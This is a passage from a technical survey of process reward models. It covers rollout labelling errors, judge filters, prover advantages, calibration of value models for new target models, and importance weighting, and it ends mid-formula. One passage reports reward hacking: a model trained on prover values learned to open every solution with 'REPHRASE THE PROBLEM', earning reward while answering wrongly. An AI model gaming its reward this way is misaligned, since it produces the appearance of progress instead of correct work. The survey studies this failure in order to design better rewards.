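Xie and colleagues use a model judge to reduce false good labels. For every rollout that reaches the right answer, the judge checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer and a judge of the same size, label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. The judge will miss corrections that the completer makes without mentioning them. It also can't remove false bad labels, because a failed rollout doesn't show whether the earlier step was right.

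To fix the remaining errors, which are mostly good steps labelled as bad, they relabel the data. They train a process reward model, use it to score its own training data, and replace any label that differs from the model's score by more than a threshold. They then retrain and repeat with a smaller threshold. This works only if a large difference usually means that the label is wrong. It can't detect a mistake in the labels that the model has also learned, because the model's scores then agree with the wrong labels.

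The test of both repairs used 128,000 solutions by Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge, and to 57.4 with both the judge and relabelling. In one solution, a step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The model trained on plain labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, while the model trained with both repairs scored it 35.8. In another solution, the score for a correct conversion from base 3 rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

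Ding and colleagues reduce the errors without a judge. They discard problems that the completer rarely solves from scratch, because many correct steps in these problems are labelled bad. This and their other changes cut the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out the problems hardest to label, so a developer who needs labels for those problems will benefit less.

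False good labels tend to occur just before the predicted error, because the completer can repair one mistake but not several. Ding and colleagues therefore use soft labels near that point and hard labels before it. They also divide each soft label by the completer's success rate from scratch:

adjusted label = min( (c / K) / success rate from scratch, 1 )

If a completer solves the problem 75% of the time from scratch and 37.5% of the time after a certain step, the adjusted label is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. This division makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable. But the divisor is the same for every step of a problem, so it cannot correct for a step that is unusually hard for the completer. It also doesn't convert the completer's value into another model's value, which requires data from that other model.

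In these experiments, the same model wrote and completed each solution. A process reward model trained on the resulting labels for 197,000 solutions from three small models reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. Ding and colleagues run rollouts only on solutions with a wrong final answer and treat every step of the others as correct, so a flawed solution that reaches the right answer still enters the training data with no errors marked.

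Zhang and colleagues remove both kinds of error by filtering for agreement, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions passed, and training on these gave an F1 far above what the unfiltered rollout labels gave and close to what the full set of judge labels gave. A larger filtered set of 1.5 million examples brought a 7B process reward model to 73.5 on ProcessBench. The 72B judge scores only 61.2 when it grades ProcessBench itself, so the trained model did more than copy the judge. The filter still lets through any error that the judge and the rollouts share.

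Their results also suggest that labelling correct steps as wrong did more damage in this setting than labelling wrong steps as correct. When they required more than one successful rollout before labelling a step correct, performance fell steadily as the requirement rose. A stricter rule mislabels fewer wrong steps but more correct ones.

Sampling error is large with only eight or 16 rollouts and needs a separate fix. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a probability distribution over the value, and scores that distribution by the probability it gives to the observed number of successful rollouts. The model can then assign low confidence to an estimate instead of fitting each noisy fraction exactly. Using this confidence to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. The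 method does not reduce any mismatch between the completer and the target.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) avoids rollouts by labelling each step according to how much it raises a model's probability of the right answer compared with wrong ones. This took 84% less time than running eight rollouts per step, and the resulting process reward model was better at finding errors. The labels still depend on the model that supplies the probabilities, here Qwen3-8B-Base.

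Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do without a completer. They train a model to give each step an error score and to predict from those scores whether the final answer is wrong, with the highest scores weighted most. To predict well, the model has to learn which steps look wrong. However, they treat every solution with a right answer as free of errors, so flawed solutions with right answers mislead this method too.

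### When a forecast of success is what one wants

The objection that rollout labels don't measure correctness is weaker when the labels are used to guide a search. In beam search, a model writes several partial solutions, keeps the most promising ones and extends them. The chance of success is a sensible criterion for choosing which to extend, because a correct step is of little use if the model cannot continue from it, and a small mistake matters less if the model will reliably correct it.

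*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of grade. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the steps so far were correct, and rollouts from the model that would later run the search supplied the forecast. In beam search on 500 competition problems, with 100 samples per problem, accuracy was 3.8 points higher with the combined score than with a correctness score alone. In a separate test of error detection, the correctness model did better on early steps and the forecasting model did better on later ones.

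How developers combine step scores also depends on the kind of label used in training. Zhang and colleagues found that for models trained on rollout labels, choosing solutions by the last step's score gave better results than choosing by the product of all the step scores, while the product worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. With rollout labels, the product counts the same expected success several times, as the sum of values did in the earlier left-or-right example.

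Another model's forecast can rank partial solutions wrongly for the model that will extend them, as with prefixes A and B earlier. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the searching model's own rollouts. They did not test a different completer, so their results support forecasting in general but don't measure how much harm a mismatch does. Some researchers choose a different completer deliberately, for reasons related to advantages rather than values.

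Most of the repairs bring labels closer to the correctness of the step, which can make them worse for estimating the target's success rate. If the target makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer, that rollout is a success. Xie and colleagues' judge would count it as a failure for the mistaken step, which is right for a correctness label but makes the estimated success rate too low. The unrepaired count from the target's own rollouts is the better label for estimating success rate, until the developer replaces or retrains the target. The old forecasts then need recalibrating for the new model.

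## Choosing a different model on purpose to judge steps

An evaluator who wants to know a model's success rate loses accuracy if a different model completes its solutions. A developer who wants to improve the model may gain from the difference. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues call the model they want to improve the base model, and they score its steps with a second model, the prover. A step's score is its advantage for the prover (the change in the prover's success rate). They add this to the base model's own value:

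effective reward = base model's value after the step + α × prover's advantage for the step

The number α sets how much the prover's part counts in the effective reward. Beam search uses this reward to choose which partial solutions to extend, and reinforcement learning uses it to choose which steps to make more likely.

### Why the base model's own advantages add nothing

The obvious prover is the base model itself. But reinforcement learning from final outcomes already uses the base model's advantages implicitly. The model writes many solutions, and training makes the steps in successful ones more likely. A single solution says little about any one of its steps, but over many solutions the noise averages out, and each step is pushed up or down in proportion to its advantage for the base model. Adding the same advantage again as a step reward gives

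advantage + α × advantage = (1 + α) × advantage

Every update grows by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate. (The effective reward contains the base model's value rather than its advantage, but the difference is the same for every step from a given prefix, so it doesn't affect the average update.) The equivalence holds only on average, so precise estimates of the base model's own advantages can still make individual updates less noisy.

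In beam search, a weak base model fails from almost every prefix, so its advantages are close to zero and a few rollouts cannot tell them apart.

### Provers that succeed from anywhere or nowhere

A very strong prover has a similar problem. If it succeeds from any prefix, its success rate is near 1 before and after every step, so every advantage is near zero. A very weak prover's success rate is near 0 throughout, so its advantages are also near zero.

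One way to vary a prover's strength is to give the base model K attempts from each prefix and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the base model succeeds with probability q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For example, a weak base model might succeed 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one, while a strong one might succeed 90% and 60% of the time.

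| Attempts (K) | Weak model, after good step | Weak model, after bad step | Gap for weak model | Gap for strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.078 | 0.266 | 0.026 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.476 | 0.490 | 0.000 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.000 |

For the weak model, extra attempts widen the gap between the two steps until the prover starts to succeed after both, while for the strong model even four attempts nearly erase the gap. So how strong the prover should be depends on the base model.

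Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy task where a small network had to write a hidden sequence of tokens and received a reward only for the complete sequence. They could set the prover's strength directly and compute its advantages almost exactly, and they found that only provers in a middle range of strength helped. With a well-chosen prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, compared with more than 10,000 when it was trained on outcome rewards alone.

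### The improvement theorem

A prover can separate the steps clearly and still mislead the base model. Suppose a step turns a geometry problem into a trigonometry problem, and the prover is good at trigonometry but the base model isn't. The prover's advantage is then positive and the base model's is negative. A good prover therefore has to meet two conditions: its advantages differ between the steps that the base model writes, and they don't conflict too much with the base model's own. Setlur and colleagues call such a prover complementary, and state a theorem about how much one small training update improves the base model:

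gain in the base model's value ≥ C × η × (D + G)

D = average variance of the prover's advantages

G = average of (prover's advantage × base model's advantage)

Here η is the learning rate and C is a positive constant. The averages run over a collection of prefixes and over the steps that the base model might write from each. The theorem assumes exact advantages, a very small learning rate and a model that can adjust the probability of each step separately.

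D measures how well the prover separates the steps. It is zero if the prover always succeeds or always fails, whichever step it continues from. G measures how well the two models agree, and it is positive if they tend to favour the same steps and negative if they tend to favour opposite ones. A best-of-K prover cannot make G negative, because its success probability, 1 − (1 − q)^K, rises whenever q does.

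The theorem appears to give the prover too much credit, however. The proof in the first version of *Rewarding Progress* reverses a sign partway through, and a direct calculation gives a different first term. The update changes a step's probability by about η × (its current probability) × (base model's advantage + prover's advantage − the prover's average advantage at that prefix). By the performance difference lemma, the gain is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the base model's advantage for the step. For a small learning rate, this comes to

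gain ≈ η × (average variance of the base model's own advantages + G)

where the averages now run over the prefixes that the base model reaches. The prover appears only in G, so separating the steps helps at once only if the base model's own advantages also differ between them.

For example, suppose the base model chooses equally often between two steps and succeeds 2% of the time after either. The prover succeeds 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. D is 0.16 at this prefix, so the published bound implies a gain from it. But if training moves the base model towards the step that works better for the prover, the base model's success rate is still 2%. The change helps only if the base model later learns to finish from the better position. That may well happen over thousands of updates, but the theorem covers only a single update.

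The practical advice still holds after the correction. In the table above, G for the weak model is still largest at a middle value of K. A useful prover can also be weaker than the base model. Suppose a strong base model succeeds 95% of the time after a clean step and 90% after a careless one, because it usually repairs the damage. A weaker prover that succeeds 60% and 10% of the time ranks the two steps the same way, but the gap between them is 50 percentage points instead of 5.

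### What the experiments found

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Running rollouts during search or training would have been too slow, so they trained a 9B model to predict the success rates, using more than 300,000 prefixes, most labelled with about 20 rollouts each.

The main search experiments used the best-of-4 version of the base model as the prover. The comparison method sampled whole solutions and picked one using an outcome reward model, which scores only whole solutions. For reinforcement learning, the comparison method used only outcome rewards.

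| Use | Base model | Gain in accuracy | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2B | 10 points | 5 times less computation |
| Beam search | 9B | 10 points | 2 times less computation |
| Beam search | 27B | 8 points | 1.5 times less computation |
| Reinforcement learning | 2B | 7 points | 6 times fewer samples |
| Reinforcement learning | 9B | 6 points | 5 times fewer samples |

The gains in the search rows may not all come from the prover, because beam search may beat choosing among finished solutions whatever the reward. A fairer comparison for the 9B model used beam search with both rewards, and the effective reward needed about an eighth of the computation that the base model's value alone needed. In reinforcement learning, three repeated runs at each model size ended within 0.3 points of each other, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gains. However, the test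 had only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points.

The best prover was often not the strongest. Among best-of-K provers for the 2B model, K = 4 did better than 2, 8, 16 or 32 at every search budget. Among provers of different model sizes, the 9B prover was best for the 2B base model and the 27B prover was best for the 9B base model. But for the 27B base model, the 9B prover did better than the 27B one.

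In reinforcement learning experiments with a 2B and a 9B prover, the 2B prover was better for both base models. It was weaker than the 9B base model from the start, and the 2B base model overtook it within a few updates, but the advantages estimated from its rollouts kept helping. With beam search, the trained 2B base model also needed at most 16 or 32 attempts to solve some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

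Setlur and colleagues tried to make the strong prover useful by giving it less credit for longer completions. A good step should then earn credit for shortening the remaining work, even if the prover would have succeeded anyway. This still did worse than the plain 2B prover. Their explanation is that a strong prover tends to ignore the base model's partial solution and start its own, so the remaining work is about the same after any step.

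Lee and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for their own, with Qwen3-8B-Base supplying the values and a 1.5B mathematics model serving as the prover. A process reward model trained on the combined labels was much better at judging individual steps than one trained on plain rollout labels, scoring 49.6 against 38.8 on the PRMBench benchmark. When the process reward models were used to choose among finished solutions, accuracy was 47.2% with the combined labels and 45.4% with the plain ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The combined labels also took 2.4 times as many tokens to produce, and part of the improvement may come from the additional rollouts rather than from the choice of prover.

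There is still no automatic way to find a good prover. A developer can estimate how well a given prover separates the steps and agrees with the base model, but Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a series of provers as the base model improves.

### Why the reward should be an advantage

A developer could instead reward each step with the prover's value after it, which is what a process reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels predicts. This can go wrong even when the base model has only one real decision to make. Suppose the prover solves a problem 90% of the time, and the base model can either answer the question or restate it. Restating it leaves the prover's success rate at 90%.

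| What the base model writes | Outcome | Sum of the prover's values | Sum of the prover's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Two restatements, then a wrong answer | 0 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8 | 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

If each step is rewarded by its value, the failed solution earns more than the correct one, because each restatement earns 0.9 for success the prover would have had anyway. If each step is rewarded by its advantage, restatements earn nothing, and a solution's total reward is always its outcome minus 0.9.

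Setlur and colleagues saw this failure in practice. When they added the prover's values to the reward instead of its advantages, the base model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Using the base model's original values as step rewards also failed. Test accuracy collapsed while the training reward kept rising.

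Using values as rewards can also change which policy is best, as in the earlier left-or-right example. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages avoid this, whichever policy supplies them. Their theorem concerns where training ends if the learner has accurate advantages and finds the policy with the highest total reward. It doesn't cover how many samples this takes, which is mostly what the experiments with provers measure, so it is compatible with the finding that the choice of prover matters. The theorem also assumes that the learner maximises the sum of advantages over the whole solution. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own prover advantage, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to their method. This is a good reason to keep the outcome reward in the formula, since a base model trained on the prover's advantages alone might learn only the steps that suit the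 prover.

### Stronger playouts and weaker search in Go

Researchers in computer Go had found years earlier that a stronger model does not always give more useful rollouts. Many Go programs evaluate a position by averaging the results of many playouts, which are rollouts to the end of the game using a fast, simple policy. The programs use these averages to decide which moves to explore further.

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tried a learned policy for the playouts in 9 × 9 Go, with GnuGo as the opponent. The learned policy gave better results than random playouts but worse results than a handcrafted policy, even though the handcrafted policy was the weaker player.

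One explanation for why a better policy can judge a position less accurately is that mistakes by the two sides can cancel out. For example, suppose a position is even, each playout contains at most one decisive mistake, and each side wins half of the playouts without one. With a poor policy, Black and White each make the decisive mistake in 40% of playouts, so Black wins 40% + half of the remaining 20%, or 50%, which is correct. With a better policy, White makes it in 5% of playouts and Black in 25%, so Black wins 5% + half of the remaining 70%, or 40%, which is too low even though both sides make far fewer mistakes.

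Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, therefore tuned the playout policy so that its results were accurate on average, even if its individual moves were not strong. On a 5 × 5 board, a policy with weights for about a hundred simple patterns had half the mean squared error of random playouts. In a simple search, it performed as well overall as a sophisticated Go engine.

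These tests used tiny boards and needed a stronger program to supply the correct evaluations. Huang, Coulom and Lin removed both limits in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* by having the program Erica evaluate 9 × 9 positions with its own search. According to *Monte-Carlo simulation balancing applied to 9 × 9 Go* (2010), balancing raised Erica's win rate against the program Fuego from 69% to 78%. The version that won 69% used playout settings from a different tuning method, so the gain doesn't come only from replacing random play.

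The Go results support only part of the case for provers, by showing that a policy's strength is a poor guide to how useful its rollouts are. But simulation balancing makes rollouts more useful by making their averages more accurate, whereas a prover can be useful even if its success rates are far from the base model's.

### A good prover can be a bad estimator

In the best-of-K table, the weak base model succeeds 10% of the time after a good step, and its best-of-4 prover succeeds 34% of the time. The prover separates good steps from bad ones more than three times as clearly, but using its success rate as an estimate of the base model's would give a figure 3.4 times too high. The base model's own rollouts estimate its success rate without bias, but using them as an additional step reward adds nothing on average to outcome rewards.

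Advantages also discard the absolute success rate, which an evaluator needs. Suppose a step raises the prover's success rate from 60% to 80% and the base model's from 10% to 30%. The advantage is 0.2 for both, so the prover's rollouts give exactly the right step reward. But they overestimate the base model's success rate by 50 points, and comparing advantages would not reveal this error.

One result in *Rewarding Progress* is probably only weak evidence that provers are good for estimation. The paper used scores at each step to predict whether the 9B base model would finish correctly, and the effective reward made fewer errors than the base model's predicted value alone, especially early in a solution. The prover's data probably compensated for errors in the trained value model, because no other score computed from the same prefix could have done better than exact values. The paper also set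 the cut-off for each step using solutions with known outcomes. After such an adjustment, a score can separate likely successes from likely failures well and still be far from the actual success rate.

For a best-of-K prover, an evaluator can recover the base model's success rate exactly, because

base model's value = 1 − (1 − prover's value)^(1/K)

With K = 4 and a prover value of 0.344, the formula gives 0.10. It works because the prover is the base model making repeated attempts. No such formula connects two separately trained models, so an evaluator who uses one to estimate the other has to learn the relationship from data on both.

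## Recalibrating a value model for a new target

A process reward model trained on one model's rollouts predicts that model's chance of success. To use it with a different target model, a developer can recalibrate it by adjusting its scores to match how often the target succeeds. The target should then correctly finish about 70% of the prefixes that score 0.7.

### Two sources of error

Qiao and colleagues split the error in a score into two parts:

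score − target's value = (score − completer's value) + (completer's value − target's value)

The score's error is the sum of the fitting error, which comes from scarce or noisy labels and imperfect training, and the continuation error at that prefix. More labels from the same completer reduce only the fitting error, and this can make the estimate worse. With three steps left in the running example, the completer's value is 0.857 and the target's is 0.512, so the continuation error is 0.345. A score of 0.80 has a fitting error of −0.057, so it is 0.288 too high. A perfectly fitted score of 0.857 would be 0.345 too high.

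To measure the fitting error, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on solutions to problems with images, where models from the InternVL2.5 series had labelled each step using 16 rollouts. They then compared its scores with held-out labels from the same source. The errors were centred on zero for problems similar to the training data, but were much larger on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems left out of training entirely.

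For the continuation error, they had InternVL2.5-2B, a small 2-billion-parameter model, continue 16 times from each prefix. The scores were too high on average for this model, both on UniGeo, which was in the training data, and on MathVision, which was not. The overestimate was larger on MathVision.

This second test measures the total error, which includes both fitting error and continuation error. On UniGeo the fitting error probably averages close to zero, so the overestimate there is good evidence that the completer was more capable than the 2B model. On MathVision, the unfamiliar problems may have added fitting error. Running the original completers from the same MathVision prefixes would have separated the fitting error from the continuation error.

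### How far published scores are off

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a published process reward model, with six target models on 500 MATH problems and 60 AIME problems. They compared the reward model's score at each prefix with the target's success rate when continuing from that prefix. The table gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the two, before and after their correction. The R1 models are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

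| Target | MATH: solved alone | MATH: error before | MATH: error after | AIME: solved alone | AIME: error before | AIME: error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |
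| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Before the correction, overestimates made up at least 70% of the squared error for every target on MATH and at least 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH results support the claim about weaker models, but on AIME the error was smallest for the weakest model and largest for the strongest. All six models usually fail on AIME, so almost any high score there is an overestimate, and stronger models may score higher because their failed solutions are more convincing.

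Label filtering is another possible cause, besides a mismatch between completer and target. This process reward model's rollout labels were filtered for agreement with a model judge, so a correct opening to a hard problem can get a high score even if the target is unlikely to finish it.

The errors after correction are small partly because the models rarely succeed on AIME. Llama-3.2-1B succeeds on 0.4% of its attempts, so predicting zero at every prefix would give a Brier score of about 0.004 or less. The corrected score of 0.003 is therefore little evidence that the value model separates good prefixes from bad ones.

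### Quantile regression on the target's own rollouts

Park and colleagues make the correction in three steps:

1. The target writes eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. The target continues eight times from every prefix of every solution, and the fraction of correct finishes is the observed success rate.
3. The developers replace the last layer of the process reward model with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. They train this layer and a small number of added parameters on the data from step 2.

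If the solutions have ten steps on average, step 2 takes 320,000 continuations.

The model cannot predict each success rate exactly, because prefixes that look alike to it can have different ones. A quantile describes this spread. The 10% quantile, for example, is the level that the success rate falls below 10% of the time. For a quantile β, a prediction q and an observed success rate p, the loss is

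β × (p − q) if p is above q

(1 − β) × (q − p) if p is below q

When β is 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size. Suppose a fraction F of the observed rates lie below the prediction q. A small increase in q lowers the loss by β per unit for each rate above q and raises it by 1 − β per unit for each rate below. The loss is smallest when these effects balance, which happens when β × (1 − F) = (1 − β) × F, or F = β. The best q is therefore the β-quantile of the observed rates.

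These are quantiles of the observed rates, which include sampling error. If the target's true success rate is 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail. So the predicted low quantiles will tend to be lower than those of the true success rates.

Simpler corrections apply one formula to every score. Temperature scaling moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but can't move them across it, so a score of 0.9 stays above 0.5 even if the target nearly always fails. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can make larger changes because they learn the observed success rate for each score. But they still treat all prefixes with the same score alike, even though a score of 0.9 may correspond to different success rates on MATH and AIME problems. In tests by Park and colleagues, these methods often helped with weak targets on MATH but did poorly on AIME. Retraining part of the model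 works better because the correction can depend on the problem and the steps so far.

The training data could take less compute to produce. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, label every prefix of a rollout with that rollout's final outcome, which requires no extra continuations. Each label is only 0 or 1, but it is correct on average for the model that produced the rollout. As that model changes, they retrain their value model on recent rollouts. Their loss also pushes the scores for successes and failures apart by a fixed margin, so the scores aren't calibrated probabilities. A developer who wants probabilities could keep the labelling method but would have to drop the margin.

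### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression can give contradictory answers, such as a 10% quantile of 0.40 and a 50% quantile of 0.35. It also predicts only the quantiles chosen before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport.

Optimal transport finds the plan for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, where moving probability further adds a larger penalty. For distributions over single numbers, this plan preserves order, so the lowest part of one distribution goes to the lowest part of the other. The plan gives the quantiles of the second distribution. In conditional optimal transport, the plan can differ between prefixes, depending on the process reward model's internal activations. Other researchers use optimal transport to evaluate whole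 responses.

Ma and colleagues train two neural networks on the original scores, these activations and the target's observed success rates. The transport plan is the slope of a convex function. This slope never decreases, so a higher quantile can't get a lower prediction than a lower quantile. The method needs the same rollouts from the target as quantile regression does, and Ma and colleagues used Park and colleagues' dataset. It needs access to the process reward model's internals but not the target's.

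Optimal transport lowered the Qwen process reward model's Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. But this quantile regression trained only a single layer on fixed activations, so the result doesn't show that optimal transport beats Park and colleagues' procedure. The MATH figures also include problems used for training.

Both corrections failed on AIME when Ma and colleagues applied them to the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model. Optimal transport increased the Brier score by an average of 52%, and quantile regression by 62%. For R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport raised the error from 0.17 to 0.47. The corrections were trained on MATH problems, so using rollouts from the target model wasn't enough when the problems changed. An evaluator should check a recalibrated model on a sample of the problems it will be used for.

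### Shifting the estimate towards lower scores

BayesianPRM, the method of Qiao and colleagues, can be used without any rollouts from the target:

1. Train 20 small scoring heads on top of one shared model, using 80% of the completer's labels.
2. Use the other 20% to train a network that gives more weight to the heads it expects to be most accurate at a given prefix.
3. Multiply each head's weight by exp(−score / 0.05), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the scores.

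The third step gives more weight to lower scores. If two heads start with equal weights and give scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the lower score gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the higher one, and the average falls from 0.85 to 0.81.

If both heads had given 0.9, the result would still be 0.9, however weak the target was. All the heads learn from the same completer's rollouts, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the completer's value, not the difference between the completer and the target. The method corrects for a weak target only if the heads happen to disagree where the target does worse than the completer.

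Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of problems with images. The average Brier score fell from 0.209 to 0.173 with InternVL3-8B as the target and from 0.249 to 0.221 with Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3-8B is from a newer generation than the models that supplied the labels. Much of the original overestimate may therefore have been fitting error on unfamiliar problems.

In another experiment, the labels for step 2 came from the target model, InternVL3-8B, using 16 of its own rollouts per prefix. The Brier score for that target fell to 0.123, compared with 0.167 for quantile regression on the same data. Replacing a fifth of the labels with the target's own reduced the error by 0.050, more than the 0.036 reduction from the whole method without them.

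### A target more able than the completer

A correction that only lowers scores makes them less accurate when they are already too low. If the completer succeeds 60% of the time from a prefix and the target succeeds 80% of the time, an accurate score for the completer is 0.2 too low for the target. Lowering it to 0.5 increases the error to 0.3. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction only lowers scores, and that making it too strong can cause underestimates.

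Their results already show signs of this. Subtracting the part of the Brier score due to overestimates leaves the part due to underestimates. The table gives this remainder for BayesianPRM and, for comparison, for quantile regression with the two targets whose MATH scores were most often too low.

| Correction | Target | Error from underestimates, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianPRM | InternVL3-8B | 0.014 | 0.025 |
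| BayesianPRM | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| Quantile regression | R1-Llama-8B | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Quantile regression | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.042 | 0.025 |

BayesianPRM roughly doubled the error from underestimates, but the total error still fell because overestimates were much more common. Quantile regression reduced the error from underestimates for both R1 models, because rollouts from the target can show that a score should rise. Optimal transport can raise scores for the same reason. However, both of these methods can overcorrect on new problems. On AIME, quantile regression increased the error from underestimates for five of the six targets.

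The 10% quantile is low by design, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the target's success rate should use the median or the mean. A low estimate is not always the cautious one. If the task is a cyberattack, for example, a low estimate understates the danger.

### What overestimation costs

Developers often have a model attempt a problem several times and let a process reward model pick the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To get at least one success with probability C, the developer therefore needs

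N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For C = 0.95, this gives 5 attempts when p = 0.5 and 29 when p = 0.1. A developer who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.1 will stop after 5 attempts, and the chance of at least one success will be 41% instead of 95%.

Park and colleagues used this formula to set the number of attempts for each problem, with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64. They used the 10% quantile for the corrected scores.

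| Target and problems | Accuracy, 1 attempt | Accuracy, 64 attempts | Original scores: accuracy (average attempts) | Corrected scores: accuracy (average attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (40.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15.0) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (61.7) |

The original scores were so high that the formula nearly always allotted a single attempt, which removed the benefit of making several. The corrected scores kept most of that benefit with fewer attempts on the two MATH targets. On AIME they reduced the number of attempts only slightly, because the formula allotted close to the maximum on nearly every problem. Even with that many attempts, accuracy remained far below 99%, because the number of attempts is capped and the process reward model doesn't always pick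 a correct one.

An estimate of p can be right on average and still lead to too few attempts. Suppose half the problems with a score of 0.5 have a success rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. With 5 attempts, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for the easy half but only 23% for the hard half, or 61% overall. Reaching 95% overall takes 45 attempts per problem. One way to allow for this is to use a low quantile. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of at least one success over the whole predicted distribution, and increase N until that average reaches C.

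### Predicting success from a record of past results

Quantile regression and optimal transport need new rollouts and another round of training for each new target. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by making the target's past results an input to the value model. The model, also called V0, receives 256 questions, a record of whether the target answered each one correctly, and a new question. It predicts the target's chance of success on the new question. To switch to another target, the user only has to replace the record.

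V0 uses a frozen language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and a small trained network to reduce these to a set of features. The 256 questions form a table with one row each, and TabPFN, an existing model for making predictions from small tables, fills in the missing result for the new question. The training data came from about 247 versions of each of three models, saved during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with success rates estimated from ten rollouts per question.

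Because these versions differed in ability, V0 could have reduced its training error by predicting each version's overall strength and ignoring the new question. To prevent this, part of the loss compares V0's predictions for two questions attempted by the same version, one it usually solved and one it usually failed. Raising or lowering both predictions together doesn't change this part, so V0 has to learn which question is harder for that version. The rest of the loss keeps the predicted probabilities close to the observed success rates.

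On questions absent from its training data, V0 gave a solved question a higher score than an unsolved one about 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an ordinary value model that the researchers kept retraining on each version's results was right 51% to 56% of the time. The mean squared error of V0's predictions was between 0.138 and 0.165, or a typical error of about 40 percentage points per question. Sampling error from the ten rollouts explains at most 0.025 of the mean squared error.

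The researchers also tested V0 on later model versions than those it had trained on, on stronger models of a different design, and on harder or more general questions. They report that its ability to rank questions remained stable. This is encouraging evidence that one value model can serve many targets, but a ranking score would be the same even if every predicted probability were twice as high as it should be. An evaluator who needs actual success rates for a new target would still have to check the predictions against some of that target's results.

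An evaluator who only wants the target's average success rate over similar questions may not need V0. If the 256 questions are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, the share that the target answered correctly estimates that average with a standard error of at most 3.1 percentage points. V0 is useful for predicting which questions the target will fail, for instance to send them to a stronger model.

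V0 makes its prediction before the target model has written anything, so it can't score a half-finished solution or detect the step where a solution went wrong. It therefore doesn't replace a process reward model. Zhang and colleagues leave making predictions partway through a solution to future work.

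## Importance weighting from one model's samples to another's

Recalibrating a value model for a new target usually requires rollouts from that target, but importance weighting does not. The evaluator uses the proxy's rollouts and gives each one a weight that depends on how likely the target is to write the same text.

### The estimator

Let p(x) be the target's probability of writing the rollout x, q(x) the proxy's probability of writing it, and f(x) its outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The importance weight is w(x) = p(x) / q(x). With N rollouts from the proxy,

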